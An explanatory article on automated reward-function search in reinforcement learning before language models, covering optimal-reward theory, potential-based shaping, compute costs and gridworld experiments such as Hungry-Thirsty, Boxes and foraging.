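# Automated search for reward functions before language models, and how much computing it used

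## Reward functions, and what it means to search for one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a number it receives after each action. The rule that produces the number is the reward function. People usually write this rule themselves and adjust it, often many times, until the program does what they want. Between about 1991 and 2021, before language models could draft such rules, several research groups tried to automate the job. They trained programs under many different reward functions, measured how well each program did what its designer wanted, and kept the reward function that gave the best result. Testing each candidate requires at least one round of training, so the amount of computing matters here nearly as much as the results.

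### Learning from reward in a small grid

A gridworld is a simulated world divided into squares, such as a four-by-four grid with food in one corner. Much of the early work on reward search used worlds not much bigger than this. The learning program is called the agent, and the environment is everything it acts on, here the squares, the food and the rules of movement. At each step the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state (here the square it occupies), and picks an action (move north, south, east or west, or eat). The simulator then returns a new state and a reward, say 1 for eating where the food is and 0 for anything else. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

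"More" needs a definition, because reward can come sooner or later. The usual one is the discounted return:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A meal on the tenth step adds γ⁹ to the return. That is 0.91 if γ is 0.99, but only 0.13 if γ is 0.8, so the choice of γ can decide whether a long walk to the food beats some smaller reward close by. The value function gives, for each state, the return the agent can expect from there under a given policy. Under a good policy the values are high near the food and fall off with distance.

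Q-learning, the algorithm behind many of the gridworld experiments, learns a close relative of the value function. It keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The entry estimates the return from taking that action in that state and choosing the best actions afterwards. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, start the table off with tiny random numbers. Their agent mostly takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability it takes a random one, so that it goes on trying things. After each step it corrects a single entry:

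Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the last term is the highest entry for any action b available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new evidence.

Suppose every entry starts at 0, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.99. The agent wanders about until it happens to eat, and the entry for eating on the food square rises to 0.1. Nothing else in the table has changed, however long the wandering took. The next time the agent steps onto the food square from the square beside it, the entry for that step rises to about 0.01. Knowledge of the food creeps backwards one square at a time. In a grid of sixteen squares this hardly matters. In a large building, where a robot might never stumble on its destination at all, it matters a great deal. (The later robot experiments replace the table with neural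 networks, since a laser scanner produces far too many different readings to list, but rare rewards cause trouble there too.)

### The objective and the reward

In the food example the reward is exactly what the designer wants, but the two can differ. The objective is what the designer wants achieved, and it is used to score a trained agent. The reward function is what the agent learns from. The gridworld papers call the objective "fitness", a term from biology. A reward function that rewards the agent for the objective and nothing else is called objective-based, or fitness-based in those papers.

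A robot shows the difference better than a grid does. Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, trained a simulated wheeled robot to drive to a nearby goal. The objective is 1 if the robot gets within a set distance of the goal and 0 if it does not. The reward is a weighted sum of six terms:

R = θ₁r₁ + θ₂r₂ + … + θ₆r₆

The terms cover each step taken, the distance still to go, collisions, turning speed, clearance from the nearest obstacle, and arrival. Chiang and colleagues decided against using the objective alone as the reward because it is sparse, meaning the robot would rarely receive anything but 0, and because it leaves out other things they needed, such as smooth driving. They wrote the six terms themselves, and their search chose only the weights, the θs. This is typical of automatic search, which covers only the set of reward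 functions that somebody has laid out for it.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that an agent can do better by the designer's standard when it learns from a different reward, because real agents are limited. They plan only a few steps ahead, perceive only part of their world, or learn with crude tools. An agent that cannot plan far enough ahead to reach food, for example, benefits from some reward for trying actions it has not taken lately, even though trying new actions does not itself provide food. This kind of indirect reward is called intrinsic reward. Sorg and colleagues criticise most research for treating the designer's goals and the agent's goals as the same, though they concede that this assumption keeps design simple. Once a designer drops it, choosing the reward becomes a separate optimisation problem, and its solution for a given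 agent and set of environments is called an optimal reward.

However, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, quote a standard textbook which holds that the reward should convey what the designer wants done, not how to do it. The advice is reasonable, since a badly chosen extra term can teach an agent to collect the extra reward and neglect the task. But Booth and colleagues also observe that practitioners seldom follow it, because sparse rewards are hard to learn from, as the robot illustrates.

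### Tuning by hand

In practice, designers adjust the reward by trial and error. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) describe this process in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated humanoid that has to travel as far or as fast as possible. The designer starts with a simple reward, such as distance travelled, trains a policy, and watches the result. The humanoid may never get going, because random flailing almost never produces a step. Or it may roll along the ground or run with its arms thrashing, which satisfies the objective but isn't what the designer wanted. The designer then adds a term, for energy spent or for keeping the torso upright, or changes the weights of the existing terms, and trains again from the start. This continues until training is manageable and the humanoid moves decently. The standard reward for this task was tuned in this way and has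 carefully chosen weights on speed, time spent alive, effort and the force of impacts.

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They also observed 30 participants, mostly graduate students with reinforcement learning experience, who had an hour to train an agent in a gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the objective is to maximize the number of steps it spends not hungry. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

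Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and 53% submitted one that failed to encode the task. One participant set −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for neither. These values seem reasonable as a ranking of the conditions, but an agent adds up its rewards. If it stays at the water and drinks forever, it collects 0.3 on most steps and avoids risking the −1 on a long trip between corners. Booth and colleagues confirm that this is the optimal policy under those values. Most participants also rated each condition by itself, without considering how the rewards would accumulate.

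The study is better evidence of how people tend to write reward functions than of what the algorithms need. Any of the available algorithms could have learned from the plain objective, but 97% of the participants embellished it. Still, if people with training make mistakes when choosing four numbers for a grid of sixteen or thirty-six squares, it is easy to see the appeal of having a machine try the alternatives and check each one against the objective.

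### Two loops, one inside the other

An automatic search keeps the structure of the hand-tuning cycle and takes the person out of the middle. Singh and colleagues describe it as two nested searches. The inner loop is the training of one agent under one candidate reward, where the agent searches for a good policy. The outer loop proposes the candidates and compares the agents that result. One pass through the outer loop, a single candidate tested by training under it, is a trial. In the version Faust and colleagues use, which belongs to the Google method named AutoRL, a trial runs like this:

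1. The outer loop picks a set of weights for the reward terms. In the first batch of trials it picks them at random, having no results to go on.
2. A new agent trains from scratch under that reward with an ordinary learning algorithm. It inherits nothing from earlier agents, and the objective plays no part in its training.
3. When training ends, the program runs the finished policy 50 times and averages its score on the objective. The reward the agent collected does not count. If it did, the search could win by making the weights bigger.
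4. The weights and the score go into a record of all trials so far. If the score is the best yet, the program also keeps the policy.
5. A statistical model of that record estimates which untested weights are likely to score well, allowing for how uncertain each estimate is, and so supplies the next candidate.

The second step takes most of the computing because the outer loop gets only one number from an entire training run, whereas an agent gets feedback on every action it takes.

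Other searches carry out these steps differently, and two of the differences affect how to read their results. Faust and colleagues score only the finished policy. Singh and colleagues score the agent's whole lifetime, including the early period when it performs badly, so a reward that merely speeds up learning earns credit. They also train agents in many randomly drawn environments under each candidate reward and average the scores. They repeat this for several settings of the learning rate and the rate of random actions, then keep the best average. Testing one candidate therefore requires training many agents, whereas AutoRL trains one per candidate.

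In either version, the score depends on both the reward function and the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues ranked thousands of reward functions for their hungry and thirsty agent, then changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, and found the new ranking almost unrelated to the old one. It is therefore safest to treat a search result as the best reward function found for that agent and training method.

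### Four ways to count the cost

Papers on reward search use four units to report how much computing and time a search took, but a single paper seldom uses all four. The simplest unit, the number of trials, shows how much of the candidate set a search explored, but not how much work each trial took. Environment steps measure the work inside the trials, where one step is one action by an agent and the simulator's response. Worker-hours measure machine time, where one worker-hour is one machine process running for an hour. Elapsed days measure how long the researcher waits for the search to finish.

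Elapsed time depends heavily on how many machines are available. A hundred training runs of ten hours each use 1,000 worker-hours, which take about six weeks on one worker or ten hours on a hundred. A search of n trials, run m at a time, takes about n/m times as long as one training run. However, Chiang and colleagues point out that m has to be much smaller than n, because the outer loop needs results from finished trials to choose new candidates better than at random.

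How searches rank by size can also depend on the unit used. Faust and colleagues set the same maximum number of trials for two learning algorithms, soft actor-critic and proximal policy optimization. Each agent trained for 2 million steps with soft actor-critic. With proximal policy optimization, each trained for about 19.8 million steps on the two simpler simulated bodies and 158.4 million on the two humanoid tasks. The searches are equal in trials, but in steps the proximal policy optimization search is about ten times as large on the simpler bodies and about eighty times as large on the humanoid tasks. The gap could be smaller in machine time, since soft actor-critic usually does more calculation per simulated step.

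Comparisons between gridworlds and robots are even more lopsided. In one of the experiments by Singh and colleagues, an agent's lifetime lasts 10,000 steps, while each robot agent of Chiang and colleagues trained for 5 million, 500 times as many. A gridworld search can therefore run far more trials than a robot search and still simulate fewer steps. Steps also differ in how much computing they take, because moving a marker on a grid requires much less arithmetic than simulating a laser scan or a humanoid's joints. Worker-hours come closest to measuring the computing a search used, but they depend on the machines of the time and on the learning algorithm. In the small gridworld of Booth and colleagues, one neural-network agent took between 3 and 11 minutes to train.

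## The theory of optimal rewards

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) gave a precise criterion for choosing reward functions. Evolution favours traits that leave more offspring, yet animals also explore and play as if these activities were rewarding in themselves. They explained this by saying that evolution works like an outer loop, keeping the reward functions whose owners reproduce most over a lifetime of learning. An engineer can judge a robot's reward function in the same way, by how well a robot that learns from it meets the designer's objective.

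### The definition

Singh and colleagues wrote the idea as a formula in 2010. With slightly simplified symbols, it is:

r* = arg max_{r ∈ R} E_{M ∼ P} E_{h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩} [ F(h) ]

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. A history, h, is the full record of what one agent observed and did in its lifetime. F is the objective, which turns a history into a number, such as the count of meals eaten. A is the agent, including its learning algorithm, settings and senses, and A(r) is that agent learning from the reward function r. M is one environment. ⟨A(r), M⟩ stands for all the histories that might result when A(r) lives in M, each with its probability. Many histories are possible because the agent sometimes acts at random and the environment may be random too. P is the range of environments the designer cares about, each with its probability, such as grids with food in any of the four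 corners, all equally likely. The two Es are averages, one over histories and one over environments. R is the set of candidate reward functions, and "arg max" picks the one with the highest average, which is the optimal reward, r*.

The reward function matters only through the behaviour it produces, so r* doesn't have to resemble F. A reward for opening boxes can be the best one for an objective that counts only meals, if agents that open boxes eat more.

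The 2009 definition covered only environments in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and only rewards that depend on that state. In 2010 Singh and colleagues extended it to environments with hidden information and to rewards that depend on the agent's whole past, such as a reward for doing something it has not done lately. They also stated that R has to contain the objective-based reward, a condition the next argument relies on.

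### Why the optimum is never worse

Call the objective-based reward r_F, and write score(r) for the double average in the formula. The argument then has two premises:

1. r_F is in R.
2. r* has the highest score of anything in R.

It follows that score(r*) ≥ score(r_F). This completes the proof, which assumes nothing about how, or how well, the agent learns. In the doctoral thesis *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) adds that the result holds even when the agent and the designer add up reward differently, for example when the agent discounts later meals and the designer counts all meals equally.

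This argument assumes that r_F is in R. If a designer's set of candidates omits it, every candidate could be worse than the plain objective. An objective may also depend on something the agent cannot observe, such as whether a customer was pleased, and then the agent cannot compute r_F. Sorg mostly sets this problem aside by assuming that the agent can observe whatever the objective depends on.

### Only limited agents gain

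The proof allows a tie, and for some agents a tie is all there is. If an agent learning from r_F already behaves in the best possible way, no other reward can improve its score. Sorg and colleagues therefore compare limited agents with an ideal one, which uses the best of all possible rules for turning past observations into actions, however much computing that takes. The scores line up like this:

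limited agent with r_F ≤ limited agent with r* ≤ ideal agent

Sorg explains that an ideal agent gains nothing from a special reward, so r* can outperform r_F only when the agent falls short of the ideal. Such limitations include shallow planning, crude learning methods, a short life and a wrong model of the environment. Seeing only part of the environment counts as a limitation here only if the agent also fails to make the best use of what it saw earlier. An agent that cannot see the food but makes the best possible use of its memory of where it has looked does as well as any agent with the same senses.

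The effect of planning depth shows the mechanism most clearly. A planner of depth d adds up the rewards it could collect in the next d steps and takes the action with the best total. If the food is more than d steps away, every total under r_F is zero, and the planner picks at random. The intrinsic reward for actions not taken recently breaks the tie and makes the planner explore the grid systematically. Sorg and colleagues tested depths from 0 to 9 in a grid where reaching food never requires looking more than eight steps ahead. From depth 8 upwards, r_F was already optimal, so the intrinsic reward brought no gain. At some intermediate depths, the best reward they found improved performance at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

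At depth 0 there was no gain either, because an agent that doesn't plan acts at random under any reward. Sorg and colleagues found a similar result with a Q-learning agent that had to swing the tip of a two-jointed arm above a line. At the coarsest setting, its value estimates were too crude for it to use the extra reward. So an agent must be limited in some way to gain from a better reward, but still capable enough to act on it.

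A designer might do better to fix the agent than to change its reward. The proper test compares the best-tuned limited agent with r_F to the best-tuned limited agent with r*, but Sorg and colleagues concede that finding the best settings is intractable. Their experiments mostly hold the agent's settings fixed and change the reward. They also varied the resolution of the agent's value estimates in the swinging-arm task, and from many starting points a better reward helped more than a better resolution. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one task and one setting.

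### Shaping, and why it often isn't enough

Designers had for years been adding extra rewards to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping. These rewards can encourage the wrong behaviour. Sorg describes a simulated bicycle whose agent received a bonus for travelling towards the goal but no penalty for travelling away from it, so the agent rode in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that rules this out. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to every state. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

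B(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the discount factor, γ, is 0.9, and the potential is 0 on one square and 1 on its neighbour. Stepping to the neighbour gives a reward of 0.9, and stepping back gives −1. The second reward comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.9, and the round trip earns a total of zero.

The same cancellation happens on any route. Over H steps, the potentials in between drop out and the discounted bonuses add up to γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state and s_H the final one. As H grows, γ^H shrinks towards zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

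Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, showed that this bonus has the same effect on a Q-learning agent as changing the initial values in its table. Suppose one agent receives the bonus, and another doesn't but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. If both agents go through the same experiences, each update changes both tables by the same amount. The tables therefore continue to differ by Φ(s) for every action in state s, so both agents rank the actions identically and, under the usual rules for choosing actions, behave identically.

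*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) treats the conditions for this equivalence as unrealistically strict, and also cites work in which shaping provably speeds up agents that learn a model of their environment. The objection is weaker for agents that use a simple table, since Wiewiora proved that the two agents choose their next action with the same probabilities. Even a perfect potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in a 25-by-25 gridworld, the benefit depends on the table's initial values.

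Wiewiora's result also matters for the never-worse argument. If Φ is 1 everywhere and γ is 0.99, the bonus is −0.01 on every step. Subtracting 0.01 from a Q-learning agent's reward at every step therefore has the same effect as starting every entry in its table 1 higher. Untried actions then look attractive, and the agent explores more. The penalty is the same whatever the agent does, so the reward still expresses only the objective. So r_F has many versions, and agents learn much better with some than with others. Comparing the best reward from a search only with the plain version, 1 for food and 0 otherwise, exaggerates the benefit of searching. Singh and colleagues avoid this by also comparing theirs with the best objective-based reward they could find, which includes a small penalty for being hungry.

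Singh and colleagues argue that shaping cannot make up for an agent's lasting limitation. Shaping's influence fades as the agent learns, and a guarantee about the best policy is of little use to an agent that will never reach that policy. An agent that cannot see where the food is, and has no memory of where it has looked, needs to keep exploring all its life. They conclude that shaping cannot produce a persistent change in behaviour. This is true of the agent in their experiment, which plans until its value estimates settle.

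The claim is too strong in general, as Sorg showed a year later. A planner that looks only H steps ahead ignores all rewards after step H. Shaping adds the term γ^H Φ(s_H) to its total for any route. If the designer sets Φ(s) to the return that the best policy would earn from s, this term supplies the missing return, and the planner acts optimally for as long as it runs. But a designer who knows those returns has already solved the task.

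Shaping fails when the agent's errors depend on the route, because two routes of equal length between the same two states always earn the same total bonus. A general reward function can assign them different rewards, and so steer an agent away from a room that its model represents incorrectly. Planners that sample possible futures, as most practical ones do, also make errors all along the route. For these planners, Sorg found that optimised rewards could outperform even the best shaping bonuses of this kind.

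### Where the guarantee stops

The inequality holds for true averages and the exact optimum. A real search tests a finite number of candidates and estimates each score from a sample of lifetimes, so its winner may owe its score partly to luck, and may even be worse than r_F. Singh and colleagues accept that finding r* is usually intractable, but say they care about reward functions that "confer advantages over others", not about absolute optimality. That is reasonable, but an advantage over r_F is then no longer true by definition and has to be demonstrated in each experiment. Sorg and colleagues did this with some care in the planning experiment, choosing rewards using runs of 10,000 steps and then measuring the chosen ones over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials.

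The optimal reward is also specific to one agent and one range of environments. Sorg illustrates this with a six-by-six grid that has worms in one corner and fish in another. Eating a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and eating a fish is worth 1, but the agent can eat a fish only if it has carried a worm there uneaten. Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. Sorg searched for the best reward separately for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For lifetimes up to 25,000 steps, the best reward produced agents that ate worms, and from 26,000 steps it produced agents that fished. Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward punished eating fish, because the agent had time to learn to fish but not enough time to benefit from it. When the agent took more random actions, the switch to fishing happened at longer lifetimes.

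A reward tuned for a lifetime of 25,000 steps would thus be a poor choice for an agent that lives twice as long. The earlier finding that a new discount factor scrambles the ranking of rewards also suggests that tuned rewards transfer poorly. However, Sorg and colleagues took the best reward for a grid with a dark room, where the agent cannot tell two squares apart, and used it in a grid with a powerful fan. The agent ate about 78 meals per 1,000 steps, compared with 81 with the reward tuned for the fan and 34 with r_F. They describe the result as small and preliminary. Transfer had a good chance of working because the agent was the same in both grids and in both needed to avoid squares where its model was wrong.

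### Weak and strong mitigation

The definition does not account for the computation needed to find r*. A reward that took a million lifetimes to find still counts as an improvement if it lets the agent eat one more meal in the next lifetime. Singh and colleagues say they were not concerned with the efficiency of the search because they wanted to show what good rewards look like.

*Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) takes into account the computing needed to find a better reward. It defines weak mitigation as the case where score(r*) > score(r_F), meaning that a better reward than r_F exists, however hard it is to find. Strong mitigation compares two ways of using a fixed computing budget, τ. The first uses all of it on a planner that pursues r_F. The second runs a planner that needs less computing and uses the rest to learn a better reward for that planner. Strong mitigation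 holds if the second scores higher when each uses the best settings that fit within τ.

Bratman and colleagues measured the budget as processor time per decision. Their agents adjusted the reward while acting, either by choosing from a fixed list or by following a gradient. The tasks were food-gathering grids, a taxi that delivers passengers, and the board game Othello. Some planners received a model of the environment, and others had to learn one.

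| Task | Where learning a reward was the better use of time |
|---|---|
| Small food grid | Below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision |
| Larger food grid, model supplied | Below about 8 milliseconds |
| Larger food grid, model learned | At every setting tested |
| Grid with dark rooms, model supplied | Below about 2 milliseconds |
| Grid with dark rooms, model learned | At every setting tested |
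| Taxi, model supplied | Below about 4 milliseconds |

The crossover points fit the theory well. With enough time per decision, the ordinary planner in the small grid looks 11 steps ahead and acts optimally, so time spent on the reward is wasted. In the taxi experiments, reward learning worked only when the agent could switch rewards according to the situation, and that version did poorly once the planner had to learn its own model.

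Othello is the most demanding of the tests, with roughly 10²⁸ positions on the full board. The reward was a weighted count of pieces, with one weight for each of the 64 squares. Each agent played 30,000 games per trial against a fixed opponent. At the deepest setting, learning the reward nearly doubled the time per decision, but the agents that learned a reward still won more often than ordinary planners given equal processor time.

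This is good evidence that a better reward can justify the computation it requires. However, the budget limits only the time per decision, not the number of games, and an ordinary planner does not improve from one game to the next. A stricter test would compare against a planner that also learns from those games.

The result also doesn't apply to searches that train a new agent from scratch for every candidate reward, because Bratman and colleagues' agents improved the reward within a single lifetime. In a footnote, they suggest that weak mitigation may still be worthwhile in such searches if the designer keeps using the reward for long enough. For example, if a search takes as much computing as 1,000 training runs, the reward it finds has to save that much computing in later use, with agents and environments similar enough for it to still work.

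## Testing every reward function in small gridworlds

The never-worse argument doesn't show how much a better reward can help or what such a reward looks like. Singh and colleagues studied both questions in three experiments, published in 2009 and 2010, in worlds small enough to try nearly every reward function. In two of them, Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes, they listed thousands of reward functions, trained agents under each one, and compared how much the agents ate. In the third, a foraging task, the reward has only two weights, so they could sample closely spaced values of the weights instead of working from a list.

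Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes use the same six-by-six grid. Walls with gaps divide it into four rooms of nine squares each. A move sometimes fails and leaves the agent where it was. The agent uses Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99 and runs continuously without restarts.

### Hungry-Thirsty: a reward for water

Hungry-Thirsty is the original version of the food-and-water task that Booth and colleagues later gave to their participants. The food and water are in two different corners, which stay fixed during the agent's life but vary between lives, so there are twelve possible layouts. A meal satisfies hunger for one step. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each step, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average. The agent has to drink in order to eat, but drinking doesn't count toward the objective.

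Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 versions of the four-number reward, with values between −1 and 1 and lives of 75,000 steps. The best set was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. A hungry agent loses 0.05 per step while thirsty and only 0.01 while not. The difference, 0.04, is the thirst penalty, and it works as a payment for drinking. A drink that lasts ten steps saves the agent about 0.4, which is nearly as much as it gets for a typical meal. (The 1.0 for being thirsty after a meal looks odd. It applies only when thirst returns just as the agent eats, so it probably has little effect.)

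The reward for drinking comes at once, wherever the food is, so the agent can learn to seek water before it has had many meals. Q-learning can learn from the food reward alone that drinking leads to eating, if it has enough time, but an untrained agent seldom manages to drink, reach the food before thirst returns, and then eat. According to Booth and colleagues, the food and water in this grid are 5 steps apart in the easiest layout and 16 in the hardest. Even if the agent walks straight from the water to the food, with no failed moves, its chance of arriving still able to eat is only 0.9⁵, or 59%, on the short route and 0.9¹⁶, or 19%, on the long one. If it wanders for 50 steps on the way, the chance is about 1 in 200.

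Singh and colleagues had predicted this division of labour. Water helps in every layout, so the reward function can include that fact from the start. The location of the water changes from life to life, so each agent has to learn it. Singh and colleagues show the policy of one trained agent, which goes back and forth along the corridor between food and water. In the rooms it rarely visits, its policy is mostly random.

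The thirst penalty also has to be the right size. Singh and colleagues grouped the rewards by thirst penalty and plotted the best score in each group. The scores peak at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range around that value outperforms the best objective-based reward. All the rewards that outperformed the best objective-based reward had a positive thirst penalty. But many other rewards kept the agent free of thirst for much more of its life than the best reward did, and those agents didn't eat often enough. The hand-written reward that gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty has the same problem to a greater degree. Under the best reward from the search, an agent that stays at the water still loses at least 0.01 per step, so it has a reason to leave.

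The thirst penalty accounts for only part of the winning reward's improvement over the plain objective. The best plain reward, with a positive number for being not hungry and 0 otherwise, did very poorly. An objective-based reward with a small penalty for hunger, which encourages exploration as described earlier, did much better. Adding the thirst penalty produced the remaining, smaller improvement.

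It is also doubtful that paying for water is best for other learners. Booth and colleagues ran their own test of 5,196 rewards, with Q-learning and the same discount factor of 0.99. Their best reward was −0.05 when hungry and 0.5 when not, whether or not the agent was thirsty. This is an objective-based reward with no thirst penalty at all. There are several possible reasons for the different result:

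- Their agents trained for 2,000 episodes of 200 steps, or 400,000 steps in total. This is more than five times as long as the lives in the 2009 experiment, and an agent with more time has less need of a hint.
- Their list did not include the value −0.01. The closest thirst penalty they could test was 0.05, and the peak in the original experiment was narrow.
- They trained ten agents per reward, so the order of rewards near the top is uncertain.

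Even the small penalty for hunger can be unnecessary with other learning algorithms. When Booth and colleagues compared 107 hand-written rewards, the plain objective came first for two of the three neural-network algorithms they tried. The thirst penalty therefore seems to help because the agent learns slowly and has little time to learn, which fits the theory that only limited agents benefit. The task is still used today. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), for example, used it in an 11-person study of reward selection.

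### Boxes: a reward for play

In Boxes, two boxes of food stand in two of the four corners, giving six equally likely layouts. When the agent opens a closed box, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open, and the food escapes. To eat, the agent must open a box and take the food on the next step. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step, and a closed box always contains food. The objective is the number of times the agent eats.

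The agent can tell from anywhere whether each box is open, half-open or closed. The reward depends on the state of the boxes and on whether the agent is hungry. Only seven combinations can occur, because the agent is always hungry except just after a meal, when the box it ate from is open. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 sets of seven reward values and reported averages over 200 sampled environments.

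Singh and colleagues ran the experiment in two versions. In one, the boxes contain food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lives for 20,000 steps, but food appears only in the second half. A reward function can't raise the score in the first half, so it can help only by preparing the agent for the second. They intended the first half as an extreme form of childhood, when an animal plays before it has to feed itself.

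The best reward in each version was:

| Situation | Food throughout | Food in second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, other box open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, other box closed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
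| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |

A box is half-open only on the step after the agent opens it, so the two half-open rows show the reward for opening a box. With food throughout, opening a box earns 0.1 or 0.2, while the other hungry situations all have small penalties. With food in the second half only, opening a box earns −0.01, a smaller penalty than the −0.05 for every other hungry step. The agent learns from differences between its options, so in both cases the rewards encourage it to open boxes.

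The second version shows the benefit most clearly. Under the best objective-based reward, every step in the first half earns −0.01 whatever the agent does, so the agent doesn't learn to prefer boxes to bare floor. When food appears, it has to learn that opening boxes leads to food, and its eating rate climbs gradually. The agent with the best reward overall has already learned where the boxes are and how to reach them, so it eats at a nearly constant rate from step 10,000 onwards.

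The best reward functions also give more reward for a meal when the other box is open. An open box closes after ten steps on average, so the other box is usually open only if the agent was there recently. The bonus therefore favours alternating between the boxes, which is what agents with the best reward do. Agents with the best objective-based reward mostly stay near one box and wait for it to close. Alternating is better because the average walk between boxes takes less than ten steps, but Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability by experiment so that alternating would be better.

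As with water, the reward for an intermediate step can be too large. Agents trained with some of the 54,000 rewards kept both boxes open more of the time than agents trained with the best one, but they opened boxes without stopping to eat.

### Foraging: a reward for going somewhere else

The foraging experiment uses a different kind of agent, which plans with an inaccurate model of its world. The grid is three squares by three. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and the agent can change corridors only in the left column. A worm lies at the dead end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at one of the other two dead ends, chosen at random. The agent can see a worm only when it is on the same square. The objective is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

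After every step, the agent updates a count of what followed each action in each situation, and it uses the proportions as probabilities. If moving right from a square led to a worm on two visits out of five, the agent estimates a 40% chance of a worm on the next visit. It then works out the best plan under this model and follows it, choosing at random only when several actions are equally good. The model's predictions depend only on what the agent sees now, even though the past also matters, because a corridor end that the agent has checked since its last meal must still be empty.

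Singh and colleagues gave the reward two parts:

reward = β_F × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The second part is 0.5 for an action last taken two steps ago and 0.95 for one last taken twenty steps ago. It is the same intrinsic reward for actions not taken recently that helped the short-sighted planners described earlier.

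For this planner, doubling both weights changes nothing, because every plan doubles in value and the order stays the same. Only the ratio of the weights and their signs matter, so every reward worth testing corresponds to a point on a circle. The search sampled points around the circle, more closely where the scores called for it, and tested the case of two zero weights separately. (This shortcut wouldn't work for the Q-learning agents, since the size of their rewards interacts with the starting values in their tables.)

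Sorg and colleagues ran the same agent with the same weights for 200,000 steps. The last column of the table converts their results to worms per 10,000 steps.

| Reward | β_F | β_c | Worms in a life of 10,000 steps | Worms per 10,000 steps in the longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective-based | 1 | 0 | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| None, so the agent acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 | 60 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 | 745 |

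An agent that pursues food and nothing else thus eats about one worm in its life, far fewer than an agent that acts at random. It gets stuck as follows:

1. At first the model contains no food, so all plans are worth zero and the agent wanders at random. Eventually it finds a worm, say at the end of the top corridor, and eats it.
2. The model now predicts a worm whenever the agent steps onto that square. The new worm is in another corridor, where the agent has never found food, so plans that lead there are still worth zero.
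3. The agent steps back one square, returns to the end of the top corridor, and finds it empty. If it had entered the square only once before, the predicted chance of a worm falls from 1 to 1/2, then to 1/3 after the next visit, and so on.
4. The prediction keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and any chance of food is better than none. The agent therefore keeps moving between the same two squares. No worm can appear there until it has eaten one somewhere else, which it never does.

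The longer runs confirm this account. With twenty times as long to live, the agent still ate fewer than two worms on average.

With the best reward, the model is just as wrong, but it no longer traps the agent. Moving back and forth between two squares repeats each action every second step, so the recency part of the reward gives 0.989 × 0.5, or about 0.49 per step. An action that the agent last took twenty steps ago gives about 0.94. The difference of 0.45 is three times the 0.147 the agent receives for a meal, so it would leave even if it were certain to find a worm there. It goes to the corridors it has gone longest without visiting, which are also the most likely to contain the worm. The small weight on food is still necessary because without it, as Singh and colleagues point out, the agent would eat only as a by-product of trying different actions.

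The best reward gives about 375 times as many worms as the objective-based one, but this comparison greatly exaggerates its advantage. The planner takes random actions only to break ties, and a designer who saw it pacing between two squares would probably add more. Random behaviour is a more sensible baseline, and the best reward gives nearly seven times as many worms as that.

Sorg and colleagues also tested an agent that remembers which corridor ends it has checked since its last meal and uses this memory to plan. It ate about 1,150 worms per 10,000 steps, while the agent with the wrong model and the best reward ate 745, or about 65% as many. That is impressive for a reward formula with two weights, but a designer who could build the memory should do that instead.

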